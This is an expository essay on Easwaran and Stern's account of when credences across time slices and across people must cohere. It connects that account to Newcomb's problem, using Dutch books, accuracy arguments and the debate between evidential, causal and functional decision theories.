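# Easwaran and Stern's "Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence" and rational choice in Newcomb problems

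## The chapter, its authors and the problem of the two boxes

In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Reuben Stern ask when one set of beliefs has to fit with another. Philosophers who model belief with probabilities mostly hold that a person's beliefs today should follow from her beliefs yesterday plus whatever she has learned since, but hardly any hold that her beliefs should match her husband's. Yet the usual arguments for agreeing with one's past self seem to work equally well for agreeing with one's spouse.

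Easwaran and Stern answer that no general rule binds her to agree with either her past self or her husband. She comes under pressure to agree with someone when they both want the same thing and are able to coordinate. A couple can meet these conditions for the length of a shopping trip, and a person's earlier and later selves sometimes don't meet them.

Easwaran and Stern's chapter is about belief, whereas Newcomb's problem, a much older puzzle, is about choice. In it, someone has to pick between two options after a very good predictor has guessed which one she will pick. Her preference before the guess can differ from her preference after it, so one might ask whether an argument about agreeing with one's past self applies to the puzzle.

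### Credences, time slices and collectives

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5, or 50%, in rain. In Easwaran and Stern's example, three friends in 2018 are discussing NASA's Perseverance rover, then two years from its planned launch. The first is 40% confident that it will launch and 30% confident that it will land safely on Mars. The second is 90% confident in the launch and 60% confident in the landing. The third adopts the first friend's 40% for the launch and the second friend's 60% for the landing.

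You don't need to know anything about rockets to see the third friend's mistake. The rover cannot land on Mars without having launched, so landing cannot be more likely than launching. Each of his credences is reasonable when someone else holds it, but together they are incoherent. Coherence is the fit between credences that rules out a sure loss, if he bets on them, or a needless loss of accuracy, if he only wants to be right. His two friends are both coherent, although they disagree widely.

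That leaves open how far the demand for fit extends. The third friend holds both numbers at the same time. Suppose instead that he had held the first in March and the second in May, or that he held one and his wife the other. To describe all these cases in the same terms, Easwaran and Stern use the idea of a time slice, which is a person at one moment. The woman who writes a shopping list at breakfast and the woman who reads it in the shop at six are two time slices of one person. A collective is any set of time slices, from one person or several, judged together. The woman's two slices form one collective, and her six o'clock slice forms another with that of her husband, who is at home heating the oven.

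She belongs to both at once, and they may pull her in different directions. If fish is on her list and her husband has just sent a message about a roast, she cannot go along with everyone. Easwaran and Stern accept that the slices of a single life ordinarily have far more in common, and far better means of keeping in touch, than two people do. But they deny that this holds in every case, and that being the same person creates the obligation to agree. They think the obligation comes from shared aims and from channels such as memory, intention and conversation, which come in degrees. They use themselves as an example. They could often talk about the chapter by computer, but they lived on different continents and at times could not reach each other, and the demand that they agree seems stronger while they are talking.

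### The authors and their other work

Easwaran works mainly in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, and moved from Texas A&M University to the University of California, Irvine, in 2023 (Easwaran 2023). Stern was at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy when the two began presenting the chapter, and is now an associate professor at Duke. The articles in Duke University's *Scholarly Works* listing for Stern are largely about how to represent causation in diagrams, how to infer it from statistics, and how it relates to rational choice.

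Simon Fraser University's *Spring 2018 Colloquium Series* (2018) announced a talk by Easwaran on 9 March, under the chapter's title and as joint work with Stern. The abstract already contains the main idea, that demands to agree exist only so far as people share interests and can coordinate their behaviour. It also goes further than the chapter, offering "purely internal reasons" for some stages of a person to disagree with others, because a mind, like a research community, might profit from a diversity of opinion. In the chapter Easwaran and Stern mostly leave that idea to future work, saying that they have no clear way to weigh the benefits of diversity against those of coherence. Putting it off seems sensible, because the case for coherence rests on a definite loss that a collective could have avoided, and they had nothing as definite to weigh against it.

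The chapter has been slow to reach print and does not appear to have come out yet. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* as forthcoming from Routledge in *Towards an Expansive Epistemology*, edited by Baron Reed and A. K. Flowerree, but gives no year. Flowerree's undated curriculum vitae, which includes talks from 2024, lists the book as still under contract and gives a slightly different subtitle. The text in circulation cites work from 2021, so Easwaran and Stern kept revising it well after the first talks.

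They have one other joint chapter, *The Many Ways to Achieve Diachronic Unity* (2018), which Cambridge University Press published online that November in a collection on self-control. Bermúdez's introduction to the collection, *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, centres on a person who resolves to wait for a large, late reward but, when a smaller one becomes available immediately, prefers the smaller one. Bermúdez groups Easwaran and Stern with the contributors who try to explain how such a person manages to keep the resolution. The pair also gave talks on "Two Dimensions of Collective Agency" between 2018 and 2020, so the comparison between a person over time and a group of people was a long-running interest of theirs.

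"Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence" does not mention Newcomb's problem in its text or references, but Easwaran and Stern have each written about it elsewhere. Stern's "Diagnosing Newcomb's Problem with Causal Graphs" is the last of ten new chapters in *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), edited by Ahmed. In "A Classification of Newcomb Problems and Decision Theories" (*Synthese*, 2019), Easwaran sorts decision theories by what they take a person to be choosing.

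### The two boxes

The philosopher Robert Nozick brought the problem to wide attention in 1969. Spencer gives the standard version in a review of *Newcomb's Problem*. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor guessed which she would do, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that she would take it alone. If the guess was that she would take both, the predictor left it empty. She knows all this and cares only about the money.

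| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick reported that friends and students found the answer obvious but split almost evenly over what it was. Professional philosophers are not much closer to agreement. Spencer cites a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, in which about 55% of respondents favored one of the two choices. Of those, roughly 40% would take one box and 60% would take two.

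Two theories of rational choice lie behind the split. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. Then learning that she has taken one box would make it 99% likely that the box is full, and learning that she has taken both would make it 99% likely that it is empty. The expected winnings are:

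- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under EDT, taking one box is therefore better by a wide margin. With these prizes, it would still be better with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The predictor acted yesterday, so nothing the chooser does today can put money into the opaque box or take it out. Call her credence that the box is full *p*. It has to be the same *p* for both acts:

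- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*. At 1%, the expected payoff is $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. At 99%, it is $990,000 for one and $991,000 for both. *p* may drop as she notices herself reaching for both boxes, but the advice stays the same.

The figures $990,000 and $11,000 appear in both sets of calculations. EDT compares the first, which assumes a 99% chance that the box is full, with the second, which assumes a 1% chance. CDT rules out this comparison because her choice cannot affect the chance that the box is full. Both theories use the same prizes and the same record for the predictor, but they differ on whether that chance may change from one line of the calculation to the next.

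Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (put online in 2022), asks whether people should act only for the sake of what they might bring about, or whether an act's association with something desirable is reason enough to do it. He points out that the two theories give the same results in normal circumstances, so intuitions about familiar cases cannot decide between them. Revising for an exam, for example, is evidence of a good result largely because it helps to produce one. In Newcomb's problem, an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it.

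### Why each side thinks it is right

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. They ask two-boxers who claim to be the rational ones, "why ain'cha rich?"

Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would urge the chooser to take both, whatever it contained. On this view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them more.

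Much of the later debate is about whether that last reply is fair. Two-boxers want to compare only people who faced the same box contents. Among those who faced a full box, the people who took both boxes are $1,000 ahead, and the same is true among those who faced an empty one. In his own chapter, as Spencer describes it, Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison should be between people with equal opportunities, but disputes what an opportunity is. He thinks it depends on the perspective of the person deliberating. An outcome is open to her if her confidence in it varies with what she intends to do. By that measure, everyone who faces a reliable but imperfect predictor has the same opportunities, so a fair comparison favors the one-boxers, who are richer on average.

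Spencer is not persuaded, because on Ahmed's definition one could improve people's opportunities just by deceiving them. Convincing the poor that hard work will make them rich would give them an opportunity in Ahmed's sense, even if they had no way to become rich. That does seem to count against the definition. It is less clear that it counts against one-boxing, since the chooser is not deceived about the predictor, which really is right 99 times in 100.

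CDT also has difficulty explaining why causation should matter so much, as Huw Price and Yang Liu argue in another of the collection's chapters. If causation depends partly on the chooser's point of view, then perhaps taking one box does cause the money to be there, and CDT agrees with EDT. If causation is fully objective, taking one box has no such effect, but Price and Liu then find it mysterious that rational choice should be tied to causation. Spencer suggests that causal theorists could say a rational person aims at whichever option is actually better, judged by what would happen if she took it. Taking both boxes is then the rational choice, and no direct link between causation and rationality is needed. Spencer admits that it is unsettled whether this account of actual value can be defended.

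José Luis Bermúdez argues in the same book that an ideally rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem. The other contributors argue or assume that such problems are possible, and some think they are common, for example in monetary policy and elections. Stern's chapter uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. There is more than one way to place the chooser in such a graph, and according to Spencer's summary, Stern holds that whether she should take one box or two depends on which way represents her agency correctly.

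So the dispute is also about what a theory of rationality should evaluate. Most of the contributors think it should evaluate the single choice at the moment it is made. Chrisoula Andreou and Preston Greene explore the alternative that it should evaluate the standing disposition to choose in a certain way. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) does not think that the wealth of EDT's followers vindicates EDT, because their success does not carry over to other kinds of problem. But Greene's comparison of how well different dispositions do favours taking one box, even when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the extra $1,000 she is leaving behind.

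A disposition lasts longer than a moment, so it spans more than one time slice of a person. Take a follower of CDT on the day before the prediction. The kind of chooser she is can still affect what the predictor does, so by CDT's own standard she would like to be someone who takes one box. The day after the prediction, CDT tells her to take both. These two time slices of her want the same money but disagree about how many boxes to take. Easwaran and Stern wrote about credences and do not discuss a case like hers, so applying their conditions to it extends their argument. When must separate time slices cohere? And where they must, does that settle what to choose when somebody has predicted the choice?

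## The couple and the bookie: when must beliefs agree?

A bookie can take money from the friend who is 40% confident that the Perseverance rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land. The bookie pays him $45 for a promise to pay $100 if the rover launches, then charges him $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it lands. Both prices look good to him, since by his own credences the promise will cost him $40 on average and the ticket is worth $60. But he is now down $10, and the ticket can't make up the loss, because if the rover lands it has also launched, and he owes the bookie the $100 he collects. He loses $10 if the rover lands or never launches, and $110 if it launches but fails to land.

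This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, though each is acceptable by the bettor's own credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the reasoning to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The reasoning also applies to people who never gamble. In one of Easwaran and Stern's examples, someone is deciding whether to move to Pasadena for a job at NASA that will be better than her current one only if the rover launches on time. The move is sure to have drawbacks but might not bring the benefit, and her credence in an on-time launch determines how large a drawback is worth accepting.

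### Changing one's mind about Mars

The friend with credences of 40% in launch and 30% in landing is safe from this bookie as long as he makes all his bets with her at one time. Her two credences also imply that her credence in landing given launch is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75%. Conditionalization is the rule that after learning *e*, her new credence in *h* should equal her old credence in *h* given *e*. So if she learns that the rover has launched, and nothing else, she should become 75% confident that it will land.

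Suppose that she will in fact move to 50%, and that the bookie knows this. Before the launch he offers her three bets, all of which she thinks fair:

- She takes $30 and promises to pay $75 if the rover launches.
- She pays $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it lands.
- She wins $15 if it launches and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The launch and landing bets together amount to a bet on landing that is called off if the rover never launches. She gains $25 if it launches and lands, and loses $75 if it launches and doesn't land. After the launch, when she is 50% confident in a landing, she accepts $50 for a promise to pay $100 if the rover lands.

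| | No launch | Launch, no landing | Launch and landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch bet | +$30 | −$45 | −$45 |
| Landing ticket | −$30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Side bet on launch | −$10 | +$15 | +$15 |
| Bet after the launch | none | +$50 | −$50 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Without the side bet, she would lose $25 after a launch and break even otherwise. Easwaran and Stern mention a side bet but don't give its size. At her credence of 40%, the fair bet that evens out the loss wins her $15 after a launch and loses her $10 otherwise, so she loses $10 either way. A bookie who knew that she would move too high, say to 90%, could build a similar book by reversing the launch and landing bets.

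### Christensen's wife

In "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), the philosopher David Christensen argued that this kind of reasoning proves too much. He imagines that he is 25% confident of rain and his wife is 50% confident. A bookie bets him $1 against his $3 that it will rain, then bets her $2 against her $2 that it won't. Each of them thinks their own bet is fair. If it rains, he pays $3 and she collects $2. If it stays dry, he collects $1 and she pays $2, so the couple lose $1 either way.

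The bookie played the same trick on the woman before and after the launch, with her earlier and later selves in place of the husband and wife. Christensen thinks it obvious that he and his wife may differ about the weather, even if they share a bank account. A guaranteed joint loss therefore can't show that two sets of credences ought to agree, but the argument for conditionalization relies on its showing this. He doesn't object to the Dutch book against the friend at the start, whose credences recommend all the losing bets at the same time.

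Rowbottom (2013), in *Group level interpretations of probability*, draws the opposite conclusion. A couple who can talk to each other and who both want to keep their money would surely be foolish to go on making such bets. Rowbottom himself discusses investments with his wife before he makes them. Donald Gillies had already extended the Dutch book argument to social groups in 1991. Easwaran and Stern see themselves as following both men, but they think the couple are at fault only when they share an aim that agreeing would serve and are able to coordinate.

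So it matters where the bookie finds the couple. In the parking lot, nothing they are doing together depends on rain, so they can disagree about it as much as they like. Couples don't ordinarily have to plan for clever bookies. Inside the shop, they are buying that night's dinner. If she is confident of sun and he is confident of rain, she may buy strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he buys a roast to eat by the fire. They will then have wasted money whatever the weather, which they could have avoided by talking.

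A political example more clearly separates the two conditions, a shared aim and the ability to coordinate. Paul and Mitch are congressmen of the same party who sit in different houses. Paul's credence that the stock market will rise in March is 2/3, and Mitch's is 1/3. Paul does something that will gain the party one point in the polls if the market rises and lose it two if the market falls. Mitch does something that will lose it two points if the market rises and gain it one if the market falls. The party loses a point in either case, and since they both want it to do well and could have conferred, they have made a mistake. Paul and Nancy, who belongs to the other party, can also together guarantee a loss for Paul's party, but Nancy may welcome this, so they haven't failed at a shared aim. Sheldon, a billionaire who runs a political action committee, wants what Paul wants, but the law forbids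 them to coordinate. If their efforts conflict, that is bad luck for the party and doesn't show that either of them is irrational.

One objection is that Paul and Mitch only need to plan what each will do in March, and can keep their opinions about the market. Easwaran and Stern reply that people making a plan don't know what choices each of them will face later. They therefore have to agree how much possible gain is worth how much possible loss, and a number that settles this is a credence. That seems right for people who will act separately on choices they can't foresee. It is less convincing for the couple in the shop, who have one dinner to buy and could choose pasta, as Easwaran and Stern suggest, while still disagreeing about the rain.

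The reply also doesn't show that Paul and Mitch must each believe the number they act on. Rowbottom treats a group's degrees of belief as betting odds that its members have agreed to use, which needn't be anyone's personal credences. Easwaran and Stern accept that we could call the agreed numbers "institutional credences" and say that Paul and Mitch have private ones as well. But they don't think the difference is very fundamental, because they regard any credence as playing a role in pursuing some goal.

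### Accuracy instead of money

People also want to be right about things on which they will never act. Accuracy arguments start from this aim and measure how far credences fall from the truth. A common measure, the Brier score, counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and squares the distance between that number and the credence. Suppose two people have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the same claim:

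- If it is true, their total error is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- If it is false, their total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.
- If both had a credence of 0.5, the total would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case.

They can therefore know, without further evidence about the claim, that they would do better in total by agreeing. Matthew Kopec's *We Ought to Agree* (2012) shows more generally that any group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging their credences. Easwaran and Stern don't insist on the average. In this example, any shared credence from just above 49% to just below 51% would also be an improvement.

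Averaging can make a pair's joint credences incoherent over time. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) consider groups whose members share values but differ in their opinions, and extend the Dutch book argument to recommend that a group's credences change by conditionalization. One of the two coherent friends is at 40% for launch and 30% for landing, and the other is at 90% and 60%. If they average before the launch, they get 65% and 45%, and news of the launch should make their joint credence in landing about 69%. If each updates alone and they average afterwards, they get about 71%. A bookie who bets with them both before and after the news can exploit this difference if they average afresh each time, even though they act on the same number at every moment.

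The squared errors apply equally to one person whose credence is 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday. But they count against her only if we add up her accuracy over both days, and some well-known accuracy arguments, including an earlier one by Easwaran, don't do this. They show only that she should now *plan* to conditionalize, which is a requirement on her at a single time. A 2020 argument by R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew does add up accuracy over time. Easwaran and Stern think that whatever justifies caring about that total can also justify caring about the total for a group.

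Pettigrew has since connected the accuracy arguments to betting. In *Should we agree?* (2022) he points out that losing to one bookie proves little, since the same credences might do well in other situations. He proposes to look at all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely she is to face them. Under natural assumptions about those weights, the practical value of a credence behaves like a measure of accuracy. Suppose two people are each offered a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price picked at random between nothing and $1, and each buys if the price is below their credence. Whether the claim is true or false, if their credences are 0.4 and 0.6 they will be one cent worse off in total, on average, than if both were at 0.5.

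This is a better argument than the bookie's because it doesn't depend on an unlikely adversary. But it still relies on adding up outcomes for different people, so it will only persuade people who care about the total. If the claim is true, the person who lowers their credence from 0.6 to 0.5 becomes less accurate for the other's benefit. One might well think that nobody should have to give up accuracy so that somebody else can have more.

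Easwaran and Stern reply, borrowing a point from Selim Berker, that even the argument that one person's credences should be coherent at one time trades accuracy about one proposition against accuracy about another. If a person may make that trade because she sees her beliefs as a single project, then people who see their beliefs as a single project may make it among themselves. The comparison shows that trades between people aren't uniquely suspect. But Berker himself concluded that both kinds of trade are a reason to give up such arguments altogether, and Easwaran and Stern say little more in response than that deriving coherence from the goals of belief is the most promising approach they know.

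Their examples limit the trade to people who share a project. Rosalind, James and Francis work down the hall from each other on the structure of a molecule. Her photographs suggest an even number of strands and the men's theory has three, so they ought to compromise. Edward and Othniel are rival fossil hunters who disagree about which end of *Elasmosaurus* the head belongs on, each 80% confident of his own answer. Their total squared error is 0.68 whoever is right, and would be 0.50 if both were 50% confident. But neither cares about the other's accuracy, so each can reasonably gamble on his own answer.

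In 1965, Julia in Berkeley and Yuri in Leningrad are both interested in Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method for telling whether equations of a certain kind have whole-number solutions. Julia is confident that no method exists if the Fibonacci numbers have a certain property, and Yuri is confident that they have it. Together they have good grounds for concluding that no method exists, but neither believes this, and the Cold War keeps them from finding out. Easwaran and Stern call this a tragedy, not a failure of reason. They admit they can't say exactly what it takes to share an aim in inquiry. Edward and Othniel also share a question, and it would be good to know why that isn't enough to unite them.

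### Saul and the drinker

The time slices of one person can also lack a common aim. Easwaran and Stern mention a lawyer who has to argue at different times that different people are guilty of the same murder. They also discuss Saul, whose values change drastically on the road to Damascus. They think he may reasonably regard his earlier self as a competitor and see no purpose in making his beliefs agree with that self's. This is plausible for beliefs that served only his old projects, but less plausible for the rest. He presumably still wants to know how far it is back to Jerusalem, and what he learned on the way out is still just as useful for that. The example works because Easwaran and Stern stipulate that his aims in inquiry have changed along with his practical ones, which must be rare.

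Coordination fails more often. Someone who drank too much last night may not remember what he learned then, and his credences this morning may not fit with the ones he had last night. Perhaps it was irrational to drink so much. His morning time slices could not have coordinated with the evening ones, given what the evening ones had done, but the whole collection of time slices could have coordinated if the evening ones had stopped drinking earlier.

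Easwaran and Stern notice this ambiguity and accept both readings as two conceptions of rationality, but this leaves much unsettled. If one member's conduct can make coordination impossible for another, then a husband who refuses to discuss dinner releases his wife from any need to agree with him. If what matters is what the whole collective could have done, a man can wake up under a demand he cannot meet. The shopping trip doesn't help us choose between the readings, since either partner could have spoken up.

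### Angela's three groups

Easwaran and Stern use "degree of unity" for how far a collective has common aims and can coordinate. Incoherence also comes in degrees, and can be measured by how much a bookie could win or by how far the credences are from coherent ones. A collective's overall irrationality depends on both its unity and its incoherence, though Easwaran and Stern offer no formula for combining them. A collective that can't be perfectly coherent should come as close as it can.

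Angela is a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of her party. Her laboratory, her church and her colleagues in the Bundestag disagree about various things. She forms a collective with each of these groups, and all her time slices make up a fourth. If she conditionalizes perfectly from one setting to the next, her credences will fit each group less well. If she instead lets them drift towards each group while she is with it, the total incoherence of the four collectives might be lower, at least on some measures, which would partly justify being swayed by company. Easwaran and Stern don't know how to weigh these demands against each other, or whether a single standard exists for doing so.

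Easwaran and Stern say that a politician who tells each neighborhood what it wants to hear still makes a personal mistake, to the extent that he cares about the joint result of his actions and could have kept his beliefs consistent. But they don't think he is always irrational all things considered. A Miami politician might approve a community center by the ocean, which makes sense only if the beachfront will be safe for decades, and also campaign for flood insurance on the ground that sea levels are rising. If the two projects need cooperation from different people and their benefits mostly don't depend on the climate, his inconsistency could be the best compromise available.

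They add that he should be open about it by flagging such beliefs as suppositions. If Christensen and his wife both adopted a credence of 50% in rain until they finished shopping, they would probably say they were supposing it. Easwaran and Stern treat supposition as short-lived belief, at the opposite end of a scale from stable belief, with no sharp line between the two.

Flagging would address the worry that voters are misled about what to expect. It would also partly concede the objection about plans, because a couple who suppose 50% for half an hour and then return to their own opinions have done something very close to agreeing on how to shop.

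### Hedden and the defenders of requirements over time

Hedden goes further than Christensen in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that what a person ought to believe never depends directly on what she believed at other times, and that she should treat her own past and future opinions as she would anyone else's. In *Individuals as groups, groups as individuals*, a post for Oxford University Press's blog, he compares memory to testimony from past selves, which deserves trust to the extent that it is reliable.

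One of his cases against conditionalization is a traveler to Shangri-La. A coin toss decides whether she goes by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the city's guardians will replace her memories of the trip with memories of the mountains when she arrives. She goes by the mountains. On the road she is certain of this, but once she arrives she should be only 50% confident, since she would have the same memories either way. Under conditionalization she would stay certain, because she has learned nothing new. Easwaran and Stern can agree with Hedden about this case, since the guardians' plan makes her memory useless for coordinating with her earlier self.

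Easwaran and Stern disagree with Hedden about the Dutch book. Hedden sees it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best by their own lights and end up with a result both like less than another they could have reached. Each of the woman's two selves, earlier and later, does well to take her own bets whatever the other does. Nobody calls two prisoners irrational for this, so he sees no reason to call two time slices irrational. But ordinary prisoners care only about themselves and are usually kept apart, whereas the woman betting on the rover wants the same money before and after the launch and can remember her earlier bets. Hedden accepts that her two selves have common interests, but says that any concern she has for her later self should already be part of her present preferences. The disagreement is then about whether one can judge a collective at all, as distinct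 from judging its members. Easwaran and Stern assume that one can, and their best evidence is how natural it is to say that the couple in the shop have blundered.

Hedden still has to explain why it seems irrational to change one's mind all day for no reason. He claims that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, so opinions should stay the same as long as the evidence does. This would require Edward and Othniel to agree if they had the same evidence, however much they hated each other. Easwaran and Stern's account is neutral on Hedden's claim.

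Jennifer Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing*, thinks that views like Hedden's are too lenient. A man with firm opinions on capital punishment reads a study that counts against them, forgets it completely, and stays as confident as before. Judged at each moment, he may have done nothing wrong, yet discarding evidence is a standard example of irrationality. Easwaran and Stern can also call him irrational, provided he cares about being right and was able to keep the study in mind.

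Easwaran and Stern have more trouble with Carr's other example, a woman whose beliefs change at random every minute, so that she is sure she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. If her time slices can't coordinate, they don't consider the sequence irrational. Carr thinks the woman clearly falls short of an ideal, as does anyone who forgets. For Carr, being unable to do better is no defense, since a man who can't stop believing contradictions isn't ideally rational either. Some of this may be a dispute over the word "irrational", since Carr doesn't mind if people reserve it for worse cases. But she makes perfect memory part of the ideal for everyone, and Easwaran and Stern have no such ideal for people whose time slices can't coordinate.

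Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. The arrow doesn't move at any single instant, but it doesn't follow that it never moves. Similarly, reasoning takes time, and one can do it well or badly even if the rationality of each momentary belief depends only on the evidence at that moment.

Suppose a friend who usually lies about her plans always keeps promises made on the thirteenth, and today, the thirteenth, she promises to come to a party. The host infers that she will come, but forgets the date at the instant he forms the belief. His evidence at that instant suggests that she will stay away, but Podgorski thinks he reasoned correctly. Podgorski wants requirements on processes like this one, in which earlier states cause later ones. He would give no credit to a person who satisfied conditionalization through a lucky series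 of lightning strikes to the head. Easwaran and Stern also care about causal connections, but only because they make coordination possible. If the lightning happened to leave her credences coherent, she would meet their standard even though she hadn't reasoned.

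## Two boxes and two twins: what exactly is being chosen?

It is harder to say what is being chosen in Newcomb's problem than in the case of the couple in the shop, who may disagree about the rain but know they are choosing dinner. The chooser takes one box or two because she planned to, and she planned to because of the sort of person she is. The predictor used some of this the day before to guess what she would do. A theory of rational choice could evaluate the act, the plan or the person.

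In his 2019 *Synthese* paper, Easwaran sorts decision theories by their points of intervention, the places in a causal model that a theory treats as chosen. He sorts decision problems by the payoffs for each combination of act and circumstance, and by the causes that make act and circumstance correlated. He first developed the idea in September 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers were working on their own alternatives to EDT and CDT.

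### From the act to the disposition

Intervening on a variable in a causal model means setting its value directly, ignoring its usual causes, leaving everything else upstream alone, and working out the effects. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a simple model of Newcomb's problem. The chooser's predisposition leads the predictor to expect her to take one box or two, which settles whether the opaque box is full. A day later, the same predisposition leads her to act. Her winnings depend on what she takes and what is in the opaque box.

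Intervening on the act cuts the link between her predisposition and what she does. The prediction doesn't change, so taking the second box gains her $1,000, and she should take it, as CDT recommends. Intervening on the predisposition preserves its links to both the prediction and the act. If she sets it to one-boxing, the predictor expects one box and she later takes one, so one-boxing wins by the same wide margin as under EDT. Here, though, the margin is calculated from the effects of the intervention, without treating her act as evidence about the prediction.

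If she made her plan last week and the predictor read it, choosing a different plan would have changed what is in the box. A plan made this morning, after the prediction, cannot affect the contents, and neither can the act. An intervention can change the contents only if it comes causally before the prediction, however deep in her character it is. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, likewise argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, using models that include how beliefs, desires and intentions cause the act.

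A theory may also have more than one point of intervention. Someone who thinks acts and dispositions both matter will reach two verdicts on Newcomb's problem, because the best disposition is to take one box and the best act is to take both. Easwaran concludes that some decision theories suggest an inherent conflict between notions of rationality that are all relevant. He discussed this as "pluralist decision theory" on the podcast *Rationally Speaking* in August 2015. Pluralism would help explain why each side finds its own answer obvious, but it is less help to the woman with the boxes, who must still choose.

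### Same payoffs, different causes

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The payoffs are exactly those of Newcomb's problem, with "no cancer" in place of "box full" and "refrains" in place of "takes one box". On the usual reading of EDT, she should refrain because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining would do nothing to protect her.

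In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the chooser's predisposition, whereas in the smoking lesion problem, the lesion produces the predisposition. Changing the predisposition would change the prediction but not the lesion. So a theory that evaluates choices by intervening on the predisposition favors taking one box and also favors smoking, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT allows in its standard form.

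Other problems keep the predictor and change the payoffs. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, wherever Death has predicted he will be. He can stay, or spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo. Under CDT, each option looks better the more he expects to choose the other. If his life is worth $1,000,000 to him, James Joyce's version of CDT leaves him 50.05% confident that he will stay. Suppose someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. He declines it, because he evaluates his options as though he already had an even chance of escaping. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wildly irrational.

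Joyce defends a similar refusal in Ahmed's collection, where the choice is between two vials, one of which a predictor has poisoned. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, finds the defense compelling. But Joyce accepts that the chooser should pay for the coin if her future self would otherwise pick a vial, and Gallow can't see why she should refuse to pay when she is about to pick one herself, by the same process and with the same risk.

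*An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, by Stern, describes a kind of problem that Easwaran's classification leaves out. Muggsy lives on a planet where two genes cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short but not which gene he has. If he doesn't smoke, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so the cancer gene is more likely to have made him short. Under EDT he therefore has a reason to smoke, although he dislikes it and it would do nothing for his health. The smoking and the cancer have no common cause. They are correlated for Muggsy only because he knows his height, so a list of the causes would not be enough to reveal the problem.

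Easwaran thinks that some issues with causal models create difficulties for decision theories in the settings where Newcomb problems arise.

### Is a choice an intervention?

Stern (2018), in *Diagnosing Newcomb's Problem with Causal Graphs*, traces the dispute to whether people intervene when they choose. The approach comes from Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who in 1994 started from the rule that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. Causal models standardly assume that two things are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or both cause something already known. An intervention has no causes within the model, so it can't be correlated with yesterday's prediction. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, but intervening to take both is not, so the rule that seemed to favor taking one box favors taking both if choices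 are interventions.

The predictor can still have an excellent record if most people don't choose this way. The chooser then has to regard herself as an exception.

Gallow accepts that EDT's verdict depends on whether one's choices are predictable, but denies that this divides EDT from CDT. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes even to someone whose choices the predictor can always foresee. That seems right about most of them. Stern's argument will appeal more to someone who wants to take both boxes and keep the rule about choosing what one expects to be better. Stern presents it in much this way in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a summary published in 2026, as a reply to causal theorists who simply say that Newcomb's problem pays people to be irrational.

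Stern also points out a gap in Meek and Glymour's argument. Suppose rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai are causally unconnected, and one of two forecasters, Jim or Kim, is right about the chances of both. Jim puts both chances at 80% and Kim puts both at 40%. Someone who trusts them equally is 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. If she sees rain in New Orleans, she should trust Jim more, and her confidence in bad air in Shanghai should rise to about 67%. So causally unconnected events can still be evidence for each other when someone is unsure of their chances. For the same reason, an intervention to take both boxes might still be evidence about the prediction.

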